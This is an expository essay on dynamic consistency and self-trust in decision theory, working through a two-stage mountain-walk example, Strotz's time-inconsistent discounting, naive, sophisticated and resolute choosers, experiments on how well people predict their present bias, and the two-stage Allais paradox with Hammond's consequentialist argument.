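# Dynamic consistency and self-trust: endorsing one's own future actions with and without foreseeing them

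## Plans, later choices and what an agent can foresee

Dynamic consistency and self-trust are ideas from decision theory, the study of how an agent should choose, given what it wants and believes. Both concern how an agent's present preferences relate to its later choices. For example, someone may intend to save for retirement but prefer one more small indulgence each time she is due to save. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* (2007) uses this case to illustrate a dynamic choice problem, in which a series of choices serves a person's lasting concerns badly even though each choice seemed to serve them well enough when she made it.

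The saver knows what she will do with the money, and she now disapproves of it. A chess player an hour before a game, or a surgeon before the first incision, cannot say what they will do, so it is harder to tell whether they would now approve of what they later do.

People often approve of their own future actions without knowing what those actions will be, even though approving of an action seems to require knowing which action it is. In *Embedded Agency*, Demski and Garrabrant (2019) mention a driver who plans a route to a new city without planning every step of the visit, and who trusts her future self to work out the rest. What this trust involves depends on what she knows about her later self.

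### A choice in two stages

In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) distinguish an agent-moment, an agent at the time of a single decision, from the lasting agent, a series of agent-moments grouped under one identity. The agent-moments in a series may or may not want the same things.

Suppose a walker sets out from a mountain hut in the morning. She can take the valley path or climb to a pass. At the pass she will see whether the sky ahead is clear or cloudy, and then cross the ridge or turn back. The walker at the hut and the walker at the pass are two agent-moments. Her day can be drawn as a decision tree, which branches at her choices and at events she does not control. Every path through the tree ends in an outcome. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* contrasts the tree with the table used for one-off decisions, which has a row for each act and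 a column for each way the world might be.

Utility is a number that represents how much the agent values an outcome. The walker's utilities are 100 for crossing the ridge in good weather, 0 for being on the ridge in a storm, 40 for turning back at the pass and 63 for the valley path. She expects that of a hundred mornings like this one, 30 would have cloud at the pass followed by a storm, 10 cloud but no storm, 10 a clear sky followed by a storm, and 50 a clear sky and no storm. At the hut, her probability of a storm is therefore 40 per cent.

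At the pass she learns something, and her probabilities should change. The standard rule is conditioning: replace each probability by the probability given what one has learned. If she sees cloud, she keeps only the 40 cloudy mornings, and 30 of those bring storms, so

P(storm | cloud) = P(storm and cloud) / P(cloud) = 0.30 / 0.40 = 0.75.

If she sees a clear sky, the same calculation gives 10/60, or one in six.

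The expected utility of an option is the sum of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. The walker can work this out for single actions and also for whole plans, where a plan (or policy) is a rule that gives an action for every situation she may face. From the hut, her plans compare like this:

| Plan | Expected utility at the hut |
|---|---|
| Climb; cross if clear, turn back if cloudy | 66 |
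| Take the valley path | 63 |
| Climb; cross whatever the sky | 60 |
| Climb; turn back whatever the sky | 40 |
| Climb; cross if cloudy, turn back if clear | 34 |

(Strictly, a valley plan also includes what she would do at a pass she never reaches. There are four such plans and they all come to 63.)

Climbing beats the valley only if she bases her next choice on what she sees in the sky. Once she has climbed, looking at the sky is worth the difference between 66 and 60 to her. I. J. Good proved a general version of this in 1967. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy recounts, he showed that an agent that maximises expected utility and learns by conditioning will always seek free evidence that may bear on its decision.

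### Working backwards

The walker can also reach her answer by backward induction, which means predicting the last choice and using that prediction to make the earlier one. At the pass under cloud, crossing has an expected utility of 0.25 × 100 = 25 and turning back has 40, so she will turn back. Under a clear sky, crossing has an expected utility of about 83, so she will cross. Climbing therefore leads to 40 with probability 0.4 and to about 83 with probability 0.6, which gives an expected utility of 66. This is more than the alternative's 63, so she climbs.

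Working backwards is appealing partly because it requires fewer comparisons. If the walker could tell thirty kinds of sky apart and had two actions open to her under each, there would be more than a billion plans for what to do at the pass. She needs only thirty comparisons if she works backwards. Demski and Garrabrant raise the same objection about size to approaches in which an agent optimises over all its reactions to observations at once, because the space of reactions is so much larger than the space of actions.

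But backward induction also involves forecasting what the agent will do, so its recommendation can differ from the best plan in the table. Suppose the walker knows from experience that the sight of the ridge changes her, and that at the pass turning back will be worth only 20 to her. Under cloud she will then cross, because crossing is worth 25. So if she climbs, she will cross whatever the weather. By the utilities she has at the hut, that plan is worth 60, and she should take the valley path instead. The plan worth 66 is still in the table and physically possible, but she would not carry it out.

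### Four things to know about a later choice

To reason this way, the walker at the hut had to know which situations could arise, what she might observe, which action she would take in each case, and what rule she would use to choose. These are easy to confuse, but an agent can know some of them without knowing the others.

Most models assume that the agent knows which situations can arise. Hammond (2026) drops this assumption in *Bounded Rationality with Subjective Evaluations in Enlivened but Truncated Decision Trees*. He reads the story of Odysseus and the Sirens, whose singing lured sailors to their deaths, as a story about incomplete decision trees. The earlier sailors thought they were choosing between a short route past an island and a long detour. Their tree had no branch on which they heard singing and stayed to die. The sorceress Kirke added that branch for Odysseus, then one on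 which the crew stop their ears with wax, then one on which they bind him to the mast. Hammond calls a tree "enlivened" when it grows in ways that nobody could have fully modelled beforehand. An agent whose tree lacks a branch has no plan for it, but she may still suspect that something is missing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes agents who have this suspicion from those who don't, because an agent can take a gap into account only if she suspects there is one.

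Not knowing what one will observe is a much less serious gap in foresight. The walker at the hut can't say whether she will see cloud, but she has a probability for it, and her plan covers both cases.

Action foresight means knowing which action one will take in each later situation. The walker has complete action foresight, even though she cannot tell a friend at breakfast whether she will cross the ridge today. She doesn't yet know what the weather will be, but if someone told her, she could say whether she would cross.

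An agent can know the rule by which she will choose without knowing which option it will select. The walker knows that at the pass she will pick the option with the higher expected utility, and because the calculation is short, she also knows which option that is. An agent can also know what she will choose without knowing the rule. A walker who has turned back under cloud on each of twenty climbs may be sure that she will do so again and have no idea why.

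Foresight can also cause trouble if an agent predicts its choice before evaluating its options. Demski and Garrabrant consider an agent that evaluates each action by conditioning on taking it. If the agent is already certain that it will not take some action, that action has probability zero, and conditioning on it means dividing zero by zero. The walker avoids this problem because her tree assigns outcomes to crossing and to turning back whether or not she ever does either. She works out the values first and then predicts her choice. An agent that predicts its own choice like any other fact about the world cannot rely on that order.

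### When the rule gives away the action

Let *f* be a decision rule and *s* a situation, where *s* includes all the rule's inputs: the options, and the probabilities and utilities the agent will have by then. If an agent knows that it will choose by *f* and that it will be in *s*, it follows that its action will be *f*(*s*), and working out which action that is takes only calculation.

An agent is logically omniscient if it knows every logical and mathematical consequence of what it knows. Such an agent therefore knows its action. Even if it is unsure which situation it will face, it knows *f*(*s*) for each situation that might arise, so it has complete action foresight. This remains true if the agent learns from experience by conditioning, because it can calculate today what it would believe after any observation tomorrow. Demski and Garrabrant conclude that, for a logically omniscient agent,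 knowing that its future actions are rational is the same as knowing that it will follow one particular optimal policy, which it can predict in advance. There are small exceptions. If two actions tie for best, the agent also needs to know how it breaks ties, and if the rule involves tossing a coin, it can know only the chances of each action.

The standard theory assumes logical omniscience, because ordinary probability theory assigns probability one to every logical truth, however long its proof. Demski and Garrabrant illustrate such an agent with Alexei, a video-game player who can hold an entire game in his head. He may be unsure which game he is playing, but he always knows what a given sequence of button presses would do in a given game.

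Nobody is logically omniscient. Suppose you will stand before two doors, and your rule is to take the left one if the ten-thousandth decimal digit of π is even and the right one if it is odd. You know the rule and the situation, and no chance is involved. But unless you have looked the digit up, you can't say which door you will take, and it would be sensible to give each a probability of one half. A logically omniscient agent would already give "left" a probability of one or zero.

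A computer can solve that case in a moment, but chess is harder. Hammond explains that every position in a simplified version of the game has a definite result under best play: a win, a draw or a loss. Take the rule "play a move that secures the best result still available". When no more than seven pieces remain on the board, published databases list perfect play, so anyone who knows the rule and the position can look up a move. At the start, with thirty-two pieces on the board, the rule is the same and the player can see the whole position, but nobody can do the calculation. The two cases differ only in how much reasoning it takes to get from what the player knows to what follows from it.

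Real players and programs therefore look only some way ahead and estimate how good the positions are where they stop. In Hammond's general version, an agent that cuts off part of a tree because it is too big to analyse attaches a "subjective evaluation" to the cut, a number that estimates what the missing part would have been worth after a complete analysis. Some chess programs get this number by playing out many partly random continuations from a position and averaging the scores. The agent can then use backward induction above the cut without knowing which moves it would make below it. A first answer to the puzzle about approving of unknown actions is thus that an agent can put a value on a later choice without being able to name it, though the value is only as good as the estimate.

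A limited agent could regain its action foresight for one or two later situations by running its modest rule in advance. To regain it for all of them, the agent would have to do now all the thinking that any of its possible later selves might need, including the great majority who will never exist. Demski and colleagues point out that, in practice, powerful agents cannot choose everything in one big computation at the start and have to do some new work when they meet a situation.

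A foreseen action is also not always the better one. In 2006 Vladimir Kramnik, then world champion, lost a game to the program Deep Fritz by making a queen move that allowed checkmate on the next turn. He said he had calculated the line at move 29 and kept rechecking it until he played the queen move at move 34. Hammond suggests that he had become fixed on the earlier plan and failed to revise his picture of the game. At move 29 Kramnik had foreseen what he would do, but he would have done better if he had looked at the board afresh at move 34.

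Provisionally, an agent is dynamically consistent if its ranking of plans in advance agrees with its later ranking of what remains of them; an earlier agent-moment has self-trust towards a later one if it does not prefer to make any of a stated set of changes to the later one's choice. The walker whom the ridge changes has neither dynamic consistency nor self-trust. At the hut she prefers turning back under cloud to crossing, but at the pass she prefers crossing. If a companion at the hut offered to hold her to turning back under cloud, she would accept, because that would raise the value of her day from 63 to 66. The chess player has no complete plan, so she can't test her dynamic consistency by laying one out. But if she were offered the chance before the game to fix her twentieth move by writing it on a card, she would refuse, even though she has no idea what she will play.

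## Dynamic consistency over time

The walker disagreed with her later self because seeing the ridge changed what she wanted. In *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*, the economist Robert Strotz (1955) showed that people can disagree with their later selves just because the date has changed, even if their tastes and circumstances turn out exactly as they expected.

Strotz imagines someone who has a fixed stock of goods to consume over a period of time and faces no uncertainty. Today she chooses the consumption schedule she likes best, and later she is free to reconsider it. Strotz concludes that in general she won't keep to the schedule.

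This happens because of how she discounts, or how much less weight she gives a pleasure because it lies in the future. Strotz separates two things that can affect this weight. Someone may care more about drinking champagne on 26 September because that is her birthday, and this reason is as strong in March as in September. But in March she may also care less about it because September is six months away. That reason fades as the date approaches, so her weights shift even though she has learned nothing new.

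Suppose a woman has twelve squares of chocolate to eat over three days. Her utility from each day's chocolate is the logarithm of the number of squares she eats that day, so each extra square adds less. She gives today's utility full weight and any later day's utility half weight. Strotz shows that in the best plan, one more unit of consumption adds the same weighted utility on every date. With logarithmic utility, this means dividing the squares in proportion to the weights, which are 1, ½ and ½. On day 0 she therefore plans to eat six squares that day and three on each of the next two days.

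On day 1 she has six squares left, as planned. But day 1 is now "today" and has full weight, while day 2 still has half. She therefore divides the six squares in the proportion of 1 to ½, eating four instead of the planned three and leaving two for day 2. She could have worked this out on day 0.

### Why a constant rate preserves the plan

Let *D*(*d*) be the weight an agent gives to utility that is *d* days away. Suppose she can have a reward worth *x* on day *s* or one worth *y* on a later day *t*. Looking ahead from day τ, she compares *x* · *D*(*s* − τ) with *y* · *D*(*t* − τ). Her ranking therefore depends on the ratio

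*D*(*t* − τ) / *D*(*s* − τ).

Under exponential discounting, *D*(*d*) = δ^*d*, where δ is a fixed number such as 0.9. The ratio is then δ^(*t* − *s*), which depends on the time between the two rewards but not on τ. As the days pass, both rewards gain value in the same proportion, so the agent never changes her mind about which she prefers.

Strotz proves that exponential discounting is the only way of discounting by delay that keeps plans from changing for every choice of rewards. The weight on a reward must fall by the same proportion with each added day of delay, which happens only when the weights are powers of a single number. Strotz calls this the "harmony case". If 1957 and 1958 have the same relative importance in 1956 as they will have in 1957, a person dividing her money between them will divide it the same way in both 1956 and 1957.

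A person can discount the future steeply and still be dynamically consistent. Suppose the woman with the chocolate starts with fourteen squares and halves the weight with each further day, so that her weights are 1, ½ and ¼. She plans to eat eight, four and two. On day 1 she has six left, with weights of 1 and ½, and she eats four and then two. She cares less about day 2 than the first woman did, but she keeps to her plan. Ericson and Laibson use "present-focused preferences" for the whole class of models that put present experience first, and they point out that such preferences need not be dynamically inconsistent or create a wish for commitment.

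### A preference that reverses

Economists often model the inconsistent kind of impatience with two numbers, β and δ. Utility today has a weight of 1, and utility *d* days away has a weight of βδ^*d*. The factor δ works as before, while β applies equally to all future utility. An agent with a β below 1 has a present bias. The woman with twelve squares has a β of 0.5 and a δ of 1, so she weights future utility half as much as utility today, however far away it is.

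Now offer her a choice between a reward worth 10 on day 1 and a reward worth 15 on day 2. Here is how she values them on each day, next to someone who has no present bias and discounts by a factor of 0.9 a day:

| Chooser and date | 10 on day 1 | 15 on day 2 | Prefers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present bias of 0.5, on day 0 | 5 | 7.5 | 15 |
| Present bias of 0.5, on day 1 | 10 | 7.5 | 10 |
| Factor of 0.9 a day, on day 0 | 9 | 12.15 | 15 |
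| Factor of 0.9 a day, on day 1 | 10 | 13.5 | 15 |

The exponential discounter values the later reward at 1.35 times the earlier one on both days. If she were much less patient, with a discount factor of 0.6 a day, she would prefer the 10 on both days (6 against 5.4, then 10 against 9).

The present-biased chooser switches because the markdown applies to both rewards on day 0, which leaves their order unchanged, but only to the 15 on day 1. She will switch whenever 15β is less than 10, or β is below two thirds. The same reversal can happen without a sharp drop between today and tomorrow. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes it with smooth curves that show the value of each reward as its date approaches. The curve for the smaller reward starts lower, but it rises steeply when that reward is close and crosses the curve for the larger one.

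### Three ways to meet a reversal

What the present-biased chooser does about this depends on what she expects of herself and on how she treats her earlier plans.

A naive chooser doesn't foresee the reversal. On day 0 she plans to wait for the 15 and predicts that she will, but on day 1 she takes the 10. She wouldn't pay on day 0 to have the early reward locked away, because she expects to wait anyway.

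A sophisticated chooser knows on day 0 that without a lock she will take the 10, and she has to take that later behaviour as given. In day-0 value, taking the 10 is worth 5 to her and waiting is worth 7.5, so she would give up as much as 2.5 of that value for a lock. If the fee came out of the day-2 reward, it could be as high as 5, because on day 0 she halves the weight of that reward too.

A resolute chooser adopts the plan to wait and then carries it out because she adopted it. She correctly predicts this on day 0, so she wouldn't pay for a lock.

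| Chooser | Predicts on day 0 | Does on day 1, with no lock | Most she would pay for a lock, in day-0 value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | Will wait for 15 | Takes 10 | 0 |
| Sophisticated | Will take 10 | Takes 10 | 2.5 |
| Resolute | Will wait for 15 | Waits for 15 | 0 |

Strotz had already described the first two. He calls people who never learn to deal with the conflict "spendthrifts". Those who recognise it can use one of two strategies. The first is "precommitment", removing the later option or attaching a penalty to it. In the example, a fine payable on the spot for taking the 10 would have to exceed 2.5, because on day 1 the 10 is worth that much more to her than waiting. Strotz says he took his own salary in twelve instalments instead of nine, giving up interest he could have used. The second strategy, "consistent planning", is for people who can't commit themselves. They discard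 every plan they would not follow through and choose the best of the rest, which amounts to the backward induction the walker used at the hut.

### Foresight without endorsement

Like the walker changed by the ridge, the sophisticated chooser has complete action foresight but does not endorse her later action. Her ranking of the two rewards reverses between day 0 and day 1, and she would pay for a lock. She therefore lacks both dynamic consistency and self-trust.

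In *Who Saves More, the Naive or the Sophisticated Agent?*, Groneck, Ludwig and Zimper (2024) model saving over a lifetime. Their naive and sophisticated agents have the same preferences at every age and differ only in what they expect their later selves to do. Telling a naive agent how her later selves will act would correct her forecast, but it would not resolve the conflict between her preferences at different ages.

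Sometimes foreseeing her later choice wouldn't change her behaviour. The woman with the chocolate ate six squares on day 0 and planned to eat three on each of the next two days. Suppose she had known on day 0 that on day 1 she would eat two thirds of whatever was left. Her best choice on day 0 would still have been to eat six, so she eats six, four and two whether or not she foresees the change. Groneck and colleagues credit this result to Robert Pollak, who proved in 1968 that naive and sophisticated agents save the same share of their wealth when utility is logarithmic.

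They extend his result to a family of utility functions with one parameter, θ, which measures how strongly a person resists shifting consumption from one date to another. Logarithmic utility has a θ of 1. Above 1, the sophisticated agent saves a larger share than the naive one. Below 1, she saves a smaller share, even though she knows she will overspend later. One explanation is that expecting her later self to divide the money badly makes saving less rewarding, but also makes it more important to leave that self enough. θ determines which effect is stronger. The result holds in simple models where people spend a fixed share of their wealth at each age, but Groneck and colleagues find that it fails when they add risky wages or limits on borrowing.

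Foresight can also make the outcome worse. Add a third reward to the earlier example, worth 24 on day 3. On day 0 the three rewards are worth 5, 7.5 and 12 to the present-biased chooser, so she would like to wait for the last one. The naive chooser passes up the 10 on day 1 because she expects to hold out for the 24, which is worth 12 to her then. On day 2 she gives in and takes the 15. The sophisticated chooser knows on day 1 that she would give in on day 2, so her real alternative to the 10 is the 15. That is worth only 7.5 to her on day 1, so she takes the 10. By the preferences both choosers had on day 0, she ends up worse off than the naive chooser, even though she predicted her own behavior correctly.

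O'Donoghue and Rabin, in *Doing It Now or Later* (1999), call this "preproperation", or doing something too soon. They find that sophistication makes it worse when the reward is immediate but reduces procrastination when the cost is immediate. Suppose a chore costs 4 on day 1, 7 on day 2, 12 on day 3 and 20 on day 4, when it can't be put off any longer. A naive chooser with a β of 0.5 always plans to do it tomorrow, because half of tomorrow's cost is less than today's full cost, so she ends up doing it on day 4 at a cost of 20. The sophisticated chooser sees on day 2 that if she waits, she will wait again on day 3. She therefore compares 7 now with half of 20 and does the chore on day 2.

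### The case for resolution

Both kinds of chooser described so far do each day whatever looks best that day. In *Rationality and Dynamic Choice* (1990), the philosopher Edward McClennen argued on practical grounds that a rational agent can do better by being resolute, because a resolute chooser sticks to a plan and so gets the benefit of a commitment without having to arrange anything that binds them.

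Suppose a lock is available for a fee of 2, taken out of the day-2 reward. The sophisticated chooser buys it and gets 13 on day 2, while the resolute chooser goes without it and gets 15. These outcomes are worth 6.5 and 7.5 respectively on both day 0 and day 1, so on both days the agent prefers the result of resolute choice. It is hard to see why rationality would require sophisticated choice when it leaves the agent worse off by her own standards on both days.

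On day 1, the resolute chooser has no lock, so she could take the 10, which she now values more than waiting. She needs a reason to wait, and Strotz had already denied that her earlier plan gives her one. In his view, it isn't rational to keep following a plan just because it was the best one when she made it, if it is no longer the best now.

McClennen rejects the assumption behind this objection, that an agent partway through a plan should treat what is left as if it were a new problem that began today. Decision theorists call this assumption separability. McClennen thinks that the plan an agent has adopted can bear on what she should do next. The chance to take the 10 exists only because she went without the lock, and she went without the lock only because she could count on herself to wait. If she were the kind of person who takes the 10, she would have reached day 1 locked in, with 13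 to come.

On day 0, this is a good reason to want to be resolute. It is less clear whether it is also a reason to wait on day 1, because by then she has already avoided the fee, and taking the 10 won't make her pay it. Someone who thinks that only the consequences still open to her can count as reasons will conclude that avoiding the fee gives her later self no reason to wait. McClennen's side has to hold that a reason for adopting a plan can remain a reason for carrying it out.

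The argument is also weaker if no lock is for sale. The sophisticated chooser then takes the 10 on day 1, which the resolute chooser's later self would have preferred. Only the day-0 self gains from resolution, so McClennen can't appeal to a benefit at both times and needs another reason to side with the earlier self. Strotz doubted that there was a general reason to do so. He compares a person over time to a family of brothers in which the eldest always divides the yearly income of an estate. Each year the eldest dies, and the next brother takes over and has his own favourites. However, Strotz suggested on practical grounds that people judge well when they divide resources between future dates, as long as none of those dates is close. This favours the day-0 self, who has no reward immediately available.

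Resolving to wait may or may not change the agent's preferences on day 1. If it makes her prefer waiting, her rankings agree and she is dynamically consistent after all, although how a decision can have this effect still needs explaining. If she still prefers the 10 on day 1 but waits anyway, she is dynamically inconsistent, but on day 0 she has no wish to alter her later choice. She then has self-trust without dynamic consistency, because she can rely on herself to wait despite disagreeing with her later preference.

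### How well people predict themselves

Measuring a person's naivety requires both her actual β and the β she expects to have later. A fully naive person expects a β of 1, while a fully sophisticated person expects her actual β.

Early studies often offered people money at different dates, but people don't have to spend money on the day they receive it. *Working Over Time* (Augenblick, Niederle and Sprenger, 2013) compared choices about money with choices about tedious work, and found little inconsistency over money and considerably more over work. Later experiments on self-prediction have therefore mostly used work.

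Augenblick and Rabin (2019), in *An Experiment on Time Preference and Misprediction in Unpleasant Tasks*, followed 100 participants for seven weeks. Participants chose how many transcription tasks to do at various wages, both immediately and on later dates, and predicted what they would choose when those dates arrived. They wanted to do 10 to 12 per cent fewer tasks when the work was immediate than when it was at any future date, which gives an estimated β of 0.83. This is a much milder present bias than the β of 0.5 in the example. Someone with a β of 0.83 would wait a day for 15 rather than take 10 today, and would take the 10 only if the later reward were worth less than about 12.

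Participants barely anticipated this change. Estimates of the β they expected were 1.00 to 1.01, almost exactly what full naivety would produce. They understood 9 to 18 per cent of their present bias according to the abstract on Rabin's website, and no more than 24 per cent according to the published abstract. Their mood when choosing was a second source of error, since they signed up for 4 to 12 per cent fewer tasks just after finishing a batch than before starting it.

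Augenblick and Rabin paid participants a bonus for accurate predictions and reminded them of what they had predicted. Participants might therefore have used their predictions to commit themselves to working more than they would later want to. But Augenblick and Rabin varied the size of the bonus at random and found no evidence that a larger one changed either the predictions or the work.

People showed more self-knowledge in the most recent measurement. Cerrone, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating present bias and sophistication over effort and money*, ran a three-day online experiment. Each day, participants chose how many jobs to do, from 3 to 13, at each of five wages, both that day and on the remaining days. Each extra job involved more typing than the one before. Participants also predicted their later choices. On average, they chose 14 per cent fewer jobs for the same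 day than for a future day, and predicted a difference of 10 per cent. Estimates of β for work ranged from 0.70 to 0.79, and estimates of the β that participants expected ranged from 0.80 to 0.88.

These figures suggest that people foresee a good part of their bias, but the evidence is weak. The analysis covers 80 of the 138 people who started, after Cerrone and colleagues removed those whose choices were most erratic. The expected β isn't significantly different from either the actual β or 1, so the averages are compatible with complete self-knowledge and with none. The share of the bias that participants understood also depends on the method of calculation. It is about three quarters when the predicted drop in tasks is compared with the actual drop, and roughly 60 per cent when calculated from the estimates of β. When Cerrone and colleagues applied Augenblick and Rabin's method to individual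 participants, they got 26 per cent, not far from the older result. About 87 per cent of predictions were within two jobs of the later choice, but the average effect of present bias was only half a job, so one can't infer much about naivety from this.

The result for individuals is clearer. Of 77 participants, 59 correctly predicted the direction of their bias, meaning whether they would want more or less work when it was immediate. Cerrone and colleagues point out that their participants predicted only a day ahead, while Augenblick and Rabin's predicted at least a week ahead, and a shorter gap may make prediction easier.

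People may be better at predicting others than themselves. Cerrone and colleagues describe an experiment that Fedyk published in 2024, in which participants had a β of between 0.82 and 0.86. They expected other participants to have a β of 0.87, which was nearly right, but expected their own to be between 1.03 and 1.05.

None of these experiments measures preferences directly. A participant who chooses less work on the day than she did in advance may have a present bias, or she may have found out that she is tired. If she regularly expects to be less tired than she turns out to be, her predictions of how much she will work will be too high even if she discounts exponentially. Strack and Taubinsky (2026), cited by Cerrone and colleagues, show that researchers who know only which option a person preferred in advance and which she preferred on the day often can't rule out that she learned something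 in between. Measuring how much work people will do at each wage, as these experiments did, makes it easier to tell the explanations apart.

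## Dynamic consistency under uncertainty, and whether rationality requires it

Suppose someone does less work than she planned because she finds out that she is tired. She has changed her mind, but she may not disagree with her earlier self. Before she knew she would be tired, she might have agreed that she should do less work if she was. When an agent learns something between planning and acting, a test of dynamic consistency has to compare what she wants now with what she earlier wanted to happen if she learned it.

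Let *E* be an event that the agent may learn about, such as cloud at the pass, and let *A* and *B* be plans that prescribe different actions only if *E* occurs. The agent is dynamically consistent if, for every such event and pair of plans, she prefers *A* to *B* in advance if and only if she prefers *A* to *B* on learning *E*.

The walker, with her original utilities, meets this condition. The plan to cross whether or not the sky is clear and the plan to cross only if it is clear differ only when it is cloudy. At the hut she prefers the plan to turn back if it is cloudy, by 66 to 60, and at the pass under cloud she still prefers to turn back, by 40 to 25.

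### Why conditioning preserves the plan

Any agent who maximises expected utility and learns by conditioning will be dynamically consistent, given some assumptions. Let *P*(*s*) be her probability for a state of the world *s*, and *u*(*A*, *s*) the utility of following plan *A* in that state. In advance, the difference between the plans is

EU(*A*) − EU(*B*) = Σ *P*(*s*) × [*u*(*A*, *s*) − *u*(*B*, *s*)].

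Outside *E* the plans have the same outcomes, so those terms are zero. Inside *E*, the definition of conditional probability gives *P*(*s*) = *P*(*E*) × *P*(*s* | *E*). Taking out the common factor leaves

EU(*A*) − EU(*B*) = *P*(*E*) × [EU(*A* | *E*) − EU(*B* | *E*)].

In advance, the plans' expected values differ by the probability of *E* times their difference given *E*. As long as that probability is above zero, both differences have the same sign, so the agent ranks the plans the same way at both times. For the walker, 66 − 60 = 0.4 × (40 − 25).

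The proof assumes that the agent has the same utilities before and after learning *E*. This assumption fails for the woman with the chocolate and for the walker who changes on seeing the ridge.

It also assumes that the agent knew all the possibilities. Hammond (2022), in *Prerationality as Avoiding Predictably Regrettable Consequences*, thinks that an agent must be free to depart from her plan when her decision tree turns out to lack a branch, because keeping to the plan could bring regrets she might have avoided.

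She must also condition correctly. Suppose the walker sees cloud and puts the chance of a storm at 50 per cent, when her own earlier probabilities imply 75 per cent. Crossing now looks worth 50 to her, more than the 40 for turning back, so she abandons a plan she had good reason to keep.

Finally, the outcomes must not depend on anyone's prediction of her choice. Suppose a hut warden predicts what the walker would do under cloud, and pays her on clear days if he predicted that she would cross. Then two plans that differ only under cloud have different outcomes under a clear sky, and the terms outside *E* no longer cancel. Counterfactual mugging, a thought experiment about a coin toss and a predictor, has this structure.

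### The Allais case in two stages

None of this gives the agent a reason to maximise expected utility in the first place. In 1953 Maurice Allais described a pair of choices in which many people don't. Mongin (2017) argues that Allais was making a point about what makes an agent rational, although most later readers have treated his example as evidence about how people behave.

The choices involve a draw from 100 tickets:

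| Lottery | Tickets 1–89 | Tickets 90–99 | Ticket 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sure million | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |
| Nearly sure | $1 million | $5 million | $0 |
| Long shot at one million | $0 | $1 million | $1 million |
| Long shot at five million | $0 | $5 million | $0 |

Many people prefer the sure million to the nearly sure lottery, and also prefer the long shot at five million to the long shot at one million. No assignment of utilities to the prizes fits both preferences. If winning nothing has utility 0, one million has utility 1 and five million has utility *v*, then preferring the sure million requires 1 > 0.89 + 0.10*v*, which simplifies to 0.11 > 0.10*v*. Preferring the long shot at five million requires the opposite, 0.10*v* > 0.11.

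These preferences violate the sure-thing principle, under which an agent who would prefer one option whether or not an event occurs should also prefer it before she knows whether the event occurs. The two lotteries in each pair pay the same on tickets 1 to 89, so only tickets 90 to 100 should affect her choice, and on those tickets the two pairs are identical.

Johanna Thoma's *Instrumental Rationality Without Separability* (2018) uses a two-stage version to show how such an agent, Frieda, comes into conflict with herself. Frieda first learns whether her ticket is among the first 89. If it is, she gets whatever those tickets pay. Otherwise, she chooses between a million for certain and a gamble with a 10/11 chance of five million and a 1/11 chance of nothing.

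Suppose Frieda assigns a utility of 0 to ending with nothing, 10 to a million and 13 to five million. She values a lottery at its expected utility, but reduces that value by a fifth if there is any risk of ending with nothing.

| What Frieda compares | Taking the million | Gambling | Prefers |
|---|---|---|---|
| In advance, if tickets 1–89 pay a million | 10 | 8.16 | The million |
| In advance, if tickets 1–89 pay nothing | 0.88 | 1.04 | The gamble |
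| After learning that her ticket is above 89 | 10 | 9.45 | The million |

If the first 89 tickets pay nothing, Frieda plans to gamble. Both options then carry a risk of nothing, so she values both less and still prefers the gamble. Once she learns that her ticket is above 89, only the gamble still carries that risk, so she values only the gamble less and takes the million. Present bias caused a similar reversal when one of two future rewards became immediate.

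Yet Frieda's utilities for money are the same as before, she knew all the possibilities, and she conditioned correctly. The proof doesn't apply to her because she doesn't value a plan by adding up a separate contribution from each event.

With other numbers, she might prefer the gamble at the second stage. She would then keep her plan in this problem but break her plan in the one where tickets 1 to 89 pay a million. Once she learns that her ticket is above 89, she faces the same two options in both problems, so if she chooses the same option in both, she must abandon one of her plans.

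A plan that an agent fails to carry out is hard to observe. Etchart-Vincent (2002), in *Adequate Moods for non-EU Decision Making in a Sequential Framework*, suggests comparing an agent's choice in the two-stage problem with the choice she makes when she must commit before the draw begins. If the choices differ, she is dynamically inconsistent.

### Hammond's argument from consequences

Leonard Savage, whose axioms for expected utility include the sure-thing principle, made Allais's choices and then decided they were a mistake. As Hammond recounts, Savage compared himself to a man buying a car for $2,134.56 who is tempted to add a radio because the total of $2,228.41 looks hardly any different. The man then realises that if he already owned the car, he would never pay $93.85 for a radio.

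Hammond builds a general argument on regrets of this kind, which the agent could have foreseen, unlike regrets about bad luck. He began the argument in 1988 with a hypothesis he called almost unquestioned, that "acts are valued by their consequences" (quoted by the philosopher Levi). Applied to decision trees, this hypothesis becomes a strong condition, usually called consequentialism. It requires that the consequences of an agent's behaviour depend only on which consequences she could have reached, not on how the tree arranges her choices. The condition also applies to any part of the tree she reaches later, which she must treat as a new problem.

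In the two-stage Allais problem, this means that Frieda can never end up with Allais's pair. If the ticket drawn is above 89, she has the same options in both problems, whatever the other tickets would have paid, so she must choose the same way in both. If she takes the million, she ends up with the sure million in one problem and the long shot at one million in the other. If she gambles, she ends up with the nearly sure lottery and the long shot at five million. A one-shot choice between two lotteries offers the same consequences as the matching tree, so she must choose the same way there too.

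Hammond's 2022 theorem gives the conditions under which some rule of behaviour could lead, in every finite decision tree, to exactly the outcomes that an agent's preferences favour among those within reach. Such a rule exists if and only if her preferences are complete and transitive, satisfy the independence axiom, and satisfy a strict sure-thing principle. The independence axiom requires that mixing two lotteries with the same third lottery, in the same proportions, never changes how the agent ranks them. Hammond's sure-thing principle has the same form as the condition for dynamic consistency: if two options differ only within *E*, the agent must rank them overall as she ranks them given *E*.

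He has to exclude events with a probability of zero. Suppose a choice between a fortune and ruin follows such an event. Viewed in advance, planning to take the fortune and planning to take ruin lead to the same lottery, so either plan is acceptable. But the agent must treat that choice the same way wherever she meets it, so she would have to count the fortune and ruin as equally acceptable everywhere.

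Hammond requires that the results of an agent's actions never depend on how a decision tree divides up her choices. He doesn't require her to stick to her plans. He expects that people will usually plan inconsistently, and he thinks this doesn't matter, because an agent acts only on the first step of whatever plan she has at the time. But his requirement covers trees she will never face, and someone who thinks the history of a risk matters has no reason to accept it even for the trees she does face.

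### Risks already borne

Machina (1989), in *Dynamic Consistency and Non-expected Utility Models of Choice under Uncertainty*, rejects the idea that an agent partway through a decision tree should treat the rest of it as a new problem. If she cares about lotteries as wholes, a risk she has already run is still part of the lottery she chose, even though the bad outcome didn't happen.

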